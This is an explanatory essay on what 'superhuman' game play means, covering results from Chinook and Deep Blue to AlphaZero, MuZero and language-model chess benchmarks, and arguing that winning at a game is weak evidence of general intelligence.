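# Superhuman Game Play, General Capability and the Definition of Capability Thresholds for Policy

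## What superhuman play means and which games machines have won

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have written game-playing programs since the 1950s, and for much of that time they have used games to measure progress in the whole field. Games suit this purpose because the rules are explicit, the result is clear, and centuries of competition have shown which people play best. By 2020, programs had beaten top human players at checkers, chess, Go and poker, and had reached professional standard or better in several video games. Researchers and journalists usually call this level of play superhuman.

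Taken strictly, superhuman means better than the best humans at a stated task under stated conditions. It describes the level of performance on that task and not the system's breadth, which is how many different kinds of task the system can do competently. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played chess extremely well but had very little breadth. IBM designed it only to defeat Kasparov, according to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, a popular history of AI. It could not have identified a face in a photograph. Deep Blue was a narrow system, one that performs well only on a single task or a small family of tasks. General capability is competent performance across a wide range of different tasks, including tasks that nobody built or trained the system to do. An ordinary adult who can cook, read a contract and learn a new card game in an evening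 has far more general capability than Deep Blue had, without being superhuman at any task.

### How the programs choose a move

Most board-game programs combine what *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) calls a search function and an evaluation function. The search function looks ahead through a branching tree of the program's legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, the program's replies to those, and so on. Few games are short enough for the program to reach the end of every branch, so it stops partway, and the evaluation function scores each position where it stopped by how good it looks. The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself, and plays the move that leads to the best score.

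Deep Blue combined this design with a great deal of hardware and chess knowledge. *Playing for More than the Win* (Epstein, 2022) recounts that it started from an opening book based on more than 700,000 grandmaster games, usually searched six to eight moves ahead, and scored positions with a formula of 8,000 terms whose weights its engineers tuned by hand. Once only about five pieces remained, it looked up the right move in a database.

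Chinook, the checkers program of Jonathan Schaeffer's team, was the first program to win a game against a human world champion at checkers. Schaeffer then used it in a 16-year effort to solve the game. The team solved checkers by proving that it ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, and Chinook has a line of play that no opponent can defeat. Epstein adds that the finished program did no learning. It stored a proof and a database of 39 trillion endgame positions.

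This approach was harder to apply to Go because its game tree is much wider. There are about 35 legal moves in a chess position and 250 in a Go position, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million positions in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Programs got around this by learning which moves deserve attention, and much of that learning came from self-play, in which a system trains by playing against copies of itself. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program already drew some of its training games from self-play and reached a decent amateur level. Hsu (2020), in *AI and Play, Part 2*, credits many of the modern techniques to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in 1992.

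AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, combined the two traditions. One neural network proposed moves and another predicted the winner, while the search sampled promising lines of play where older programs would have tried every one. The networks learned first from records of human games and then from self-play. (Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero dropped the human games.)

### The record

The table gives the best-known results, with the conditions that headlines tend to omit.

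| Date | System and game | Opponent | Result | Method | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s; 2007 | Chinook, checkers | Human world champion; later the game itself | Won a game against the champion; proof that perfect play is a draw | Search and an endgame database | Proof covers play from the opening position |
| 1992–1998 | TD-Gammon, backgammon | Top human players | About level with them | Neural network, self-play | Dice add luck |
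| May 1997 | Deep Blue, chess | Garry Kasparov, world champion | 3½–2½ | Search, hand-tuned evaluation | Six games; purpose-built machine |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo, Go | Lee Sedol, a leading professional | 4–1 | Neural networks, search, human games, self-play | Five games, full-size board |
| April 2019 | OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | OG, world champions | 2–0 | Self-play | 17 of 117 characters; some items missing; scripts made purchases |
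| July 2019 | Pluribus, six-player poker | 13 professionals, five at a time | Ahead after 10,000 hands | Self-play and search | No-limit Texas hold'em |
| October 2019 | AlphaStar, StarCraft II | Players on the public ladder | Above 99.8% of ranked players | Human games, then a league of competing agents | Full game on the official server |
| 2020 | Agent57, 57 Atari games | Fixed human scores; no live opponent | Above the human score on all 57 | Trial and error, with a bonus for novelty | Best score reached during training |

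Whether a result in this table counts as superhuman depends on who the system played against, under what rules, and, where the result covers many games, how the researchers averaged the scores.

### Against whom

Chess players compare strength by Elo ratings, named after Arpad Elo, the physicist who devised them. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result when they meet. If player A leads by D points, then

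Expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a lead of 400 points, the power of ten is 10^(−1), or 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, about 0.91. Over a hundred games, that could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding a thousand points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. A rating therefore shows where a player stands within a pool of opponents and does not measure anything those opponents do not test.

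A reliable rating also requires many games, and the famous matches were short. If two teams are exactly equal, a given one of them will win the first two games 25% of the time, so a 2–0 result is weak evidence that the winner is stronger. An exactly equal player would win at least four games of five about 19% of the time. Deep Blue won its match by a single game, and Distillations attributes Kasparov's decisive blunder partly to nerves, because a glitch had made the machine play a random move in the first game and he could not decide whether the move showed human interference or ingenuity. Programs now outplay people at chess by a wide margin, but the evidence for that comes from the many games played since 1997.

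Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) write in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that one showmatch cannot prove that OpenAI Five broadly understands the challenges human players may present, so they opened the system to the public for four days. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. Excluding the 3,140 wins in which the human side abandoned the game, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams did beat it. Strong Go programs have also since lost to people who play in deliberately odd ways. A second Dota system of the same design, trained from scratch, then won more than 98% of its games against the version that had beaten the champions. That is a lead of over 670 points on the Elo scale, so the best human team was playing far below the highest level possible.

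Luck is a bigger problem in poker, and researchers again dealt with it by having the program play many hands. Carnegie Mellon University, where Pluribus originated, reports that each of the 13 professionals who played against the program had won more than $1 million at poker. Two well-known players, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, also each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost. Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker* estimates that the program would have won about $5 a hand if each chip had been worth a dollar. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* claims that Pluribus is stronger than top human professionals, and the quality of its opponents supports that claim about as well as a poker experiment can.

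AlphaStar's play in StarCraft II was extraordinary but not superhuman. StarCraft II is a war game in which players run an economy and an army at the same time. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that the system reached Grandmaster, the top league of the game's public ladder, with all three factions and placed above 99.8% of officially ranked players. On a ladder of 100,000 people, the remaining 0.2% would be 200 players. Hsu writes that AlphaStar beat the top players, citing DeepMind's announcement from earlier in 2019, but the ladder result supports a weaker claim.

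On Atari games the opponent is a number. The Arcade Learning Environment, a standard test, lets programs play dozens of games written for the Atari 2600 console, and a 2015 DeepMind paper by Mnih and colleagues supplied a human score for each. Researchers turn raw points into a human-normalised score:

Normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play).

On this scale, random play scores 0% and the reference human scores 100%. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, random play earns 1.7 points and the human earns 30.5. An agent with 300 points would score (300 − 1.7)/(30.5 − 1.7), or about 1,036%.

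Whether that is superhuman depends on who scored the 30.5, and researchers describe this person differently. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), which still uses the 2015 numbers, describes the player as a professional. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, refer to an average human. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, label the same baseline a beginner's.

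Toromanoff and colleagues collected human world records for 58 Atari games and found that the median record was about 4,400% of the usual human score. They then rescaled the scores so that random play counted as 0% and the record as 100%. On this scale, Rainbow-IQN, their own agent and the strongest they tested, had a median score of 3.1%. It beat the record on four games.

The comparison is harsh on the agent, since a record is a specialist's best result, often after hours of play, while the agent's figure is an average over 100 attempts. Agent57 came later, so the 3.1% does not describe it, but the point about the baseline still applies. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) concede in *Agent57* that the usual scores may underestimate what humans can do. Their claim of performance above "the standard human benchmark" is accurate, but it would be inaccurate to call that performance "superhuman".

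*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) adds the requirement that a superhuman agent learn as quickly as people do. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human score in the game Skiing, which is about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Learning speed is better left out of the definition of superhuman, since a slow learner may still become the stronger player, but it is important for judging how a system would cope with something new.

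### Under what rules

Dota 2 is a team game in which each of ten players controls one "hero", and the choice of heroes affects the rest of the game. OpenAI Five supported 17 of the 117 heroes, which allows 19,448 possible sets of ten, compared with about 89 trillion for the full pool. The comparison gives some idea of how much of the game was missing, though it exaggerates the gap because many of those sets would call for similar play. Berner and colleagues also removed items that let a player control several units at once, and used hand-written scripts to set the order in which equipment was bought.

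OpenAI Five also had a different interface, receiving all its information about the game as tables of numbers at every step, whereas a human has to click around the map to see the same things. Its reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds, compared with roughly 250 for a typical human response to a visual stimulus. Berner and colleagues do not believe these differences biased the comparison much, and they may be right. The match established that OpenAI Five was better than the world champions at a version of Dota 2 limited to 17 heroes.

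AlphaStar played under conditions closer to the ordinary game. DeepMind (2019) states that it played on the official server with the same maps and conditions as human players. Of the two video-game results of 2019, the win over world champions came under altered rules, and the result under normal rules fell short of the best humans. Combining them into "AI beats humans at complex video games" makes a stronger claim than either result supports.

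Whether an agent counts as superhuman can even depend on how long each game is allowed to run. Many Atari experiments stop each game after 5 or 30 minutes, and in easy games, where a competent agent never dies, the score grows with the time allowed. Toromanoff and colleagues found that Rainbow-IQN beat the world record on no games with a 5-minute limit, one with a 30-minute limit, and four with no limit.

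### Averaged how

Researchers usually summarize results across 57 games with one number, and choosing the mean or the median can reverse the conclusion. Suppose an agent scores 10,000% of the human score on one game and 50% on each of the other 56. Its mean is (10,000 + 56 × 50)/57, or about 225%. Its median, the middle score when all 57 are ranked, is 50%. Judged by the mean, the agent seems more than twice as good as a person, even though it is half as good on every game except one.

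The median is also flawed, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, because zero scores on nearly half the games leave it unchanged. An agent that scores 110% on 29 games and 0% on the other 28 has a median of 110%. They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. It gives 50% for the first agent above and about 57% for the second, both sensible figures. It can still miss total failure on a dozen games, since those scores fall in the bottom quarter, which it drops.

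One agent in *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025), for example, has a mean of 31.3 times the human score and a median of 4.1 times. Part of the reason for such gaps is that in some games the maximum score is barely above the human score. The best possible result in Skiing is 108% of the human score, which is too low to offset the 27,469% that MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans with a model it has learned, scored on the shooting game Beam Rider.

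Badia and colleagues therefore also report a capped score, which counts anything above 100% as 100% and so rewards an agent only for closing gaps. Their figures for Agent57 and MuZero show what the cap does:

| Measure over 57 Atari games | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,382% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 89.9% |
| Games above the human score | 57 | 51 |
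| 5th percentile | 117% | 0.03% |

MuZero has the higher mean and median scores, and Agent57 does better on every other measure in the table. MuZero's best scores were higher, but it failed completely on a few games, including Venture, where it did no better than random play. The first two rows of the table mostly measure how high an agent scores, while the others mostly measure how consistently it plays well across the narrow range of Atari games.

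Agent57's wins in all 57 games also need qualifying. Badia and colleagues report the highest score the agent reached at any point in training, averaged over six runs. In a different Atari test, Agarwal and colleagues found that switching between this convention and the score at the end of training changed the results by more than the real differences between algorithms. Agent57 also learns each game separately, so the 57 results don't come from a single trained agent that can play every game.

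These measurements cover only performance within the games. Chinook cannot lose at checkers but can do nothing else, so a machine can play a game perfectly without having any broader ability. Other machines' victories could still be more informative than Chinook's. Hsu asks whether expertise in game playing transfers to the real world and whether it can lead to general intelligence. Answering yes requires a further premise connecting skill at a game with ability outside it.

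## The argument from winning a game to general intelligence

The premise that usually fills this gap is that no player, human or machine, can reach the top of the game without general intelligence. The argument then runs:

1. Playing the game at champion level demands general intelligence.
2. The machine plays at champion level.
3. Therefore the machine has general intelligence.

If both premises are true, so is the conclusion. The second is well supported for chess, Go and poker, so the argument depends on the first. That premise has to hold for machines as well as people, because if chess required general intelligence only in people, a machine could win without having any.

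### Early versions

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote one of the first chess programs in the 1950s. In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), they suggested that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The claim is hedged and concerns what the programmers would have learned about intelligence more than what the machine would possess. Simon was less cautious about the date: according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

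Douglas Hofstadter came closer to stating the first premise outright. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he asked whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone. He guessed that there would not, because any program that good would be able to do much more than play chess. Such programs "will be programs of general intelligence", he wrote, and one might turn down a game by saying "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

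In the same year, a backgammon program called BKG beat the human world champion. Epstein describes it as a tree search with an evaluation function of only six hand-made features. Dice make one match weak evidence about who is stronger, but BKG clearly did not have general intelligence.

In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis revisited Hofstadter's guess after Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue in 1996. The program could already beat almost anyone, and Davis considered the prediction disproved. Deep Blue could not talk about poetry or even chess. It could not answer "What is checkmate?" or work out whether a bishop now on a black square would ever stand on a white one. It could only produce an extremely good next move. Its win over Kasparov a year later was a clear counterexample to the first premise.

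### Chess and intelligence in people

Deep Blue's win is consistent with the weaker premise that skill at a game usually goes together with general intelligence, so that a win is at least a sign of it. People who find this plausible are generally thinking of human players, in whom psychologists have measured the connection.

In a 2016 meta-analysis, Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.24 between chess skill and cognitive abilities such as fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Differences in ability therefore account statistically for about 6% of the variation in chess skill (the square of the correlation). For fluid reasoning, the correlation was about 0.32 among unranked players and 0.14 among ranked ones. Some of that drop probably reflects selection, since people who find chess very hard tend to give up before they earn a rating. Strong players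 are somewhat brighter than weak ones on average, but a chess rating is a poor guide to a person's score on an intelligence test.

Learning chess does not seem to produce general ability. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed experiments in which schoolchildren took chess lessons and then tests of mathematics, reading or reasoning. The researchers were looking for transfer, which is improvement on one task from training on another. Children who took lessons did moderately better than children who carried on as usual. But few researchers gave the comparison group a new activity of its own, and when they did, the advantage almost disappeared. Much of the apparent benefit may have come from the novelty of the lessons.

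Work on memory suggests why so little transfers. An article in The Conversation describes an experiment in which experts and novices looked at a chess position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. The experts did much better when the position came from a real game, but their advantage almost disappeared when the experimenters had scattered the pieces at random. The usual explanation is that experts have spent years on one game learning many common groups of pieces, which is little use for remembering anything else. Epstein notes that the top young Go students in Japan attend boarding schools that teach nothing but Go, and often turn professional by age 12.

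### Why the human correlation need not hold for machines

Even if chess skill correlated strongly with other abilities in people, the correlation would be a bad guide to machines built to play. People differ at chess partly because they differ in memory, attention and reasoning, and the correlation arises because they use those same faculties for everything else. An engineer can leave those faculties out and supply only what the game needs. Similarly, people who sprint fast tend to be good at the long jump because both use the same muscles, but a motorcycle is faster than any sprinter and cannot jump.

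Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, according to The Conversation, while a person examines three to five at most. *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), from a leading AI conference, had already observed that human players reason quite differently from chess programs, and that people use the same kinds of reasoning on many other problems. If chess skill is a sign of broader ability in people, the likely cause is these kinds of reasoning, which the programs did not use.

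They could do so because, as the AI researcher John McCarthy remarked in a passage quoted by Chess Programming Wiki, chess programs rely on the limited effective branching of the game's tree of moves. Fast hardware can therefore make up for a lack of understanding. A few researchers built programs that choose moves by recognizing patterns, as people seem to. One of them, CHUMP, plays mediocre chess. AlphaGo's networks used learned patterns far more successfully, but those patterns were all about Go.

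By the time of *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (1983), Newell himself was separating the tasks that programs perform, such as game playing and medical diagnosis, from the functions that an intelligent system needs, such as recognition and acquiring knowledge. He described the two as almost orthogonal, meaning that they vary nearly independently. He still held that any intellectual work of sufficient scope requires all the functions, but chess has turned out to have less scope than it seemed to have in 1958.

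### How much evidence a win provides

A win does not prove that a machine is general, but it could still make this more probable. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let G mean that the system is general, N that it is narrow, and W that it wins. Then

P(G | W) = P(W | G) × P(G) / [P(W | G) × P(G) + P(W | N) × P(N)].

Here P(G) is the prior probability that the system is general, before anyone sees the result, and P(G | W) is the probability after seeing it win. The other two quantities are the probabilities that a general system and a narrow one would win.

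The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose that 1% of systems are general and win with probability 0.9, while the rest are narrow systems that were built for this game and win half the time. Out of 10,000 systems, 100 are general and 90 of those win. The other 9,900 are narrow and 4,950 of those win. Only 90 of the 5,040 winners are general, so a win raises the probability that a system is general from 1% to about 1.8%.

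Now suppose that nobody prepared the system for the game, and that a narrow system would win it only 1% of the time. The winners would then be the 90 general systems and just 99 narrow ones, so the probability that a winner is general would be 90/189, or about 48%.

A general system had the same chance of winning in both cases, so the two results differ only because a narrow system could have won more easily in one than in the other. Even if a general system were certain to win, the probability that the first system is general would rise only from 1.8% to 2.0%. The strength of the human opponent matters just as little, unless a stronger opponent is harder for narrow systems in particular. This is why researchers interested in generality use unfamiliar games.

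By this reasoning, wins at famous games are especially poor evidence of general intelligence. Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, an opinion piece about AlphaGo's victory, argues that special-purpose machines will outpace general human intellect wherever someone can state the goal precisely. A specialized machine has no overhead from abilities that the task does not use. The claim fits the record in games, whose goals are as precise as any, though it is too sweeping as a general law. It implies that a narrow system is likely to win at any well-known game that engineers have put enough effort into.

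Wins at several games add up as evidence of generality only if one trained system wins them all. In the first example, a win multiplies the odds that the system is general by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Ten independent wins at ten such games would multiply the odds by about 357 and raise the probability to about 78%. If ten programs each win one game, each program has only a 1.8% probability of being general. The same reasoning applies to Agent57's Atari scores, which came from 57 separately trained players.

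### Broadly capable systems that play badly

The calculation gave a general system a 0.9 chance of winning. We can check whether that is reasonable by looking at large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They write code, translate and answer questions about law or medicine, so they can do a far wider range of tasks than any game program. If general capability were enough for champion-level chess, these models should play chess very well.

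Language models did not play well in 2025. In August, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, announced Kaggle Game Arena, a public contest for language models, and *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* quotes him as saying that they played "not very well atm!" In the benchmark *LLM CHESS* (2025), the strongest reasoning models played mostly against an engine weakened to beginner level, with ratings between 250 and 750.

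They have improved a great deal since. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had three leading models play 32 games each against chess engines of known strength, and rated them on the scale of the chess site Lichess. The table adds the score that the Elo formula predicts for each player against a median-strength grandmaster. The figure for the network from Leela, an open-source chess engine, comes from Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), which reports on the same research.

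| Player | Kind | Rating | Expected score against a median grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela network, without search | Trained only for chess | 2987 | 81% |
| Median grandmaster | Human | 2730 | 50% |
| QUEEN | Small language model joined to the Leela network | 2697 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General language model | 2201 | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General language model | 2071 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General language model | 1822 | 0.5% |

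The best general model in this test would beat most amateurs and would score about one point in every twenty games against a typical grandmaster. The engine's network is rated nearly 800 points higher than that model, even without the search that engines normally use.

Newer models have not closed the gap. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first among language models on chessbenchllm, an anonymous online leaderboard, in mid-November 2026, with a rating of 2243 on a similar Lichess scale. The site converts this to about 2130 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, which requires 2500 for the grandmaster title. GPT-6 Astra was rated 1996. Carbon's rating is based on only 13 games, with a margin of error from 2038 to 2449. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from February, was rated 2178 with a similar margin, so the leaderboard shows no clear progress at the top in nine months.

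Ratings like these also depend on the harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. chessbenchllm rates GPT-5.6 Sol at 1587 on its high setting, almost 500 points below the figure in the table. In chessbenchllm, a model that plays an illegal move gets one more try, then loses the game if that move is also illegal. In *Game Arena*, it gets three more tries and has to play without tools (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026). A model with permission to run code could install a chess engine and copy its moves. The tests measure how well the models play unaided, which remains well below the level of specialised engines.

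### What the language models' results imply

These results show that 0.9 was far too high. They do not show that language models lack general capability, since most generally capable people play chess badly. Suppose a general system beats a champion only 5% of the time, while a purpose-built narrow one still wins half the time. Of the 10,000 systems, 5 general and 4,950 narrow ones would then win, so a win lowers the probability that a system is general from 1% to about 0.1%. Under present conditions, someone who learns only that an unknown program has beaten a grandmaster should become more confident that it is a chess engine.

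Chess ratings give little support to the idea that chess is a useful measure of breadth, even when the comparison is between language models. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* claims that language models rely on pattern recognition and intuition in a way that mirrors human play, in which case a stronger player might be a more capable model overall. But on chessbenchllm, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a model from 2023, is rated 1643, while GPT-5.5, from April 2026, is rated between 378 and 523 on the settings that let it reason before moving. A program that picks moves at random is rated 400. Illegal moves may partly explain why GPT-5.5 is rated so close to the random program, which never makes one. Still, few people would rank GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct above GPT-5.5 for general capability. The older model probably learned more from records of chess games.

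Skill at one game does not predict skill at another very well. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had ten language models play both chess and two-player poker, with 40 chess games and 20,000 poker hands for each pair. Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess but eighth at poker, where it lost money. GPT-5.2 won the poker comfortably and came fourth at chess. The rank correlation between the two games was about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Ten models are too few for a precise figure, but the correlation should have been much higher if both games drew on a single ability to play strategic games.

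Specialised training has a much larger effect. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) estimates a rating of 2630 for a Llama-type model trained on chess, against about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Bhaskar and colleagues' QUEEN combines the Leela network with a language model small enough to run on a laptop, and seven rounds of training raised its rating from 1782 to 2697. Novaknown reports that the language model rates only 514 without Leela. That figure is for the early version rated 1782, which lost every game without the network. How the finished model would play without Leela is unknown, but the early result suggests that most of QUEEN's playing strength came from the network.

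QUEEN also shows that a program can be much better at playing chess than at understanding it. It can explain its moves in fluent English, which Deep Blue could not. But when Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade explanations for their use of chess concepts, QUEEN scored 2.76 out of 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.30 and Sol itself 3.61. Sol is not an impartial judge of its own work, but both general models outscored QUEEN, which would easily beat them at chess.

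### First steps and moving standards

Someone who accepts all this can still claim, more modestly, that a win is a step towards general intelligence even if the winner has none. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticized AI research for decades, called this the first-step fallacy. The mistake is to treat every improvement in a program as progress along a single line towards human-level intelligence. Dreyfus liked his brother Stuart's comparison, in which the first monkey to climb a tree claims to have made progress towards landing on the moon. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, listed this mistake first of four in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), and observed that commentators had hailed Deep Blue as a first step.

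Hofstadter came to a similar view. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he asks in Longreads' *the man who would teach machines to think*. He thought the program revealed nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard.

AI researchers' standard reply is that critics keep moving the target. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, observed that whenever a computer did something that had seemed to need intelligence, such as playing good checkers, critics said that it was not thinking. On this account, chess counted as a test of intelligence until a machine passed it. Hofstadter's change of mind is easy to read this way, since in 1979 he thought that only a general intelligence could beat everyone at chess.

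Davis called Hofstadter's prediction disproved, but then said that Kasparov's victory proved Hofstadter right "in a deeper sense". He argued that Kasparov won by stepping back from the game, working out where the program was weak and exploiting it, which took a capacity for abstraction that the machine lacked. But Davis added that the essential point would remain even if a later program overcame this advantage. He may well be right about abstraction, but Kasparov's victory was not much evidence for his view if a defeat would not have counted against it.

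Scientific American defends changing the standard by arguing that human intelligence constantly redefines and extends itself. It concedes too much to those who complain about the change, because if the standard always moves to whatever machines cannot yet do, no achievement could ever count as general intelligence.

A better defence is that people learned something from how the machines won. In 1958 nobody had written a strong chess program, and it was reasonable to think that a narrow one would almost never beat a champion. On that assumption, a win would have been strong evidence of generality, as in the 48% case. Deep Blue showed that fast search and hand-tuned scoring were enough to win, which moved chess into the 1.8% case. Critics who lowered their opinion of chess as a test for this reason were responding to evidence. The complaint is fair against critics who lower it but cannot identify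 the narrow method that won.

Critics can protect themselves by naming a test in advance. Davis nearly did this when he listed simple questions about chess that Deep Blue could not answer. Current chatbots can explain what checkmate is, so anyone who treated such questions as the test of understanding in the 1990s should now give language models some credit for understanding.

The first-step fallacy shows that success at a game need not be progress towards general intelligence, but it does not show that such success never is. Tree climbing contributed nothing to rocketry, but chess and Go programs could have contributed to broader systems if engineers were able to reuse something from them, most likely the training method.

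## General training methods and the narrow systems they produce

A training method can be general even if every system it produces is narrow, just as a key-cutting machine can make a key for almost any lock even though each key opens only one. A general system can do many kinds of task, whereas a general training method is one that engineers can apply to many tasks with little redesign, even if they have to train a new system from scratch each time.

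DeepMind's AlphaZero used one method to learn chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). But Silver, Hubert and colleagues state in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that they trained a separate instance for each game, so the network that learned chess cannot play Go. Scientific American's 2018 article *"Superhuman" AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games* describes AlphaZero as "not limited to just one function like previous game-playing technologies", which is true of the method but not of each trained network.

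### The network, the search and the self-play loop

AlphaZero builds on AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in 2017 in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. AlphaGo Zero merges AlphaGo's two neural networks into one, which takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a value, an estimate of who will win.

Before each move, a tree search uses the network to explore 1,600 lines of play. Each line starts from the current position and, at every step, follows the move with the highest total of

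Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N).

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the probability the network gave the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The total visits are the sum of N over all available moves, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has a Q of 0.10, a probability of 0.5 and 80 visits, so its total is 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.16. Move B has a lower Q of 0.05 and a lower probability of 0.1, but only 4 visits, so its total is 0.05 + 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.25. The search therefore tries B next. If B keeps turning out badly, its Q falls and the search returns to A. By the end, the most visited move is usually a better choice than the move the network initially gave the highest probability.

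The program can therefore learn from its own search. It plays a game against itself and records, for each position, the share of visits π that each move received and the final result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty that discourages large weights. The first term is large when the network's value v was far from the result, and the second when its move probabilities p differed from the search's choices. The better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search produces better examples to learn from.

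AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played 4.9 million games in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours.

### What each version dropped

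DeepMind removed more human input with each new version, as the table shows.

| Program | Games | What the designers dropped | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Go | – | Rules, human games, hand-made features |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | Human games and hand-made features | Rules, scoring, board layout, symmetries |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Chess, shogi, Go | Symmetries and most tuning for each game | Rules and a board encoding for each game |
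| MuZero (2019) | The same three and 57 Atari games | Rules inside the search | Legal moves in the current position, and a working game that reports the score |

The symmetries in the table are specific to Go, where rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change how good a position is for a player. AlphaGo Zero used this to get eight training examples from each position. AlphaZero didn't, because chess lacks these symmetries: pawns only move forward. AlphaZero also estimated the expected result instead of the probability of winning, because chess games can end in draws. The preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) called the algorithm "fully generic". The version published a year later called it "more generic" than AlphaGo Zero, which is fairer because people still wrote out the rules of each game.

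AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then the champion chess engine. That is a score of about 57%, or a lead of about 52 Elo points. It won 91% of its games against the best shogi program and 61% against AlphaGo Zero. Training took nine hours for chess and 13 days for Go, with 5,000 of Google's specialized chips generating the training games.

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each imagined move, list the legal replies and recognize the end of a game. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), replaced the rules in all three uses with a model it learns. One part of the network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and an imagined move, and predicts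 the next hidden state and any points scored. A third predicts good moves and the likely outcome. The hidden state need not resemble a real board, as long as the predictions made from it are accurate.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Its designers' claim that it did so without any knowledge of the rules is true only of the search. The program received a list of legal moves at the start of each search, and a real copy of the game determined the result of each move it played.

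### What the method still needed

All these programs had a clear score, a game that took little computation to run, and a huge number of attempts. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second for three days of training. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. MuZero used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, or about ten and a half years of continuous play. A version trained on 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of play, reached a median score a little over a third as high.

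These conditions exclude even many games. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that MuZero does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. The programs that succeeded at poker and StarCraft II also used self-play, but their designers had to combine it with different techniques.

Engineers could use a general training method to build a specialist for every task on a fixed list, provided each task came with a score and a simulator, and add a program that picks the right specialist. The collection would still not be a general system, because most tasks in ordinary work have neither a score nor a simulator, and a general system also has to handle tasks that nobody listed. A collection of game players, for example, could not help someone with a lease. There would be a much stronger case for ignoring the distinction between method and system if a method could produce a new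 specialist within minutes, from a few examples and without anyone building a simulator.

### Turning mathematics into a game

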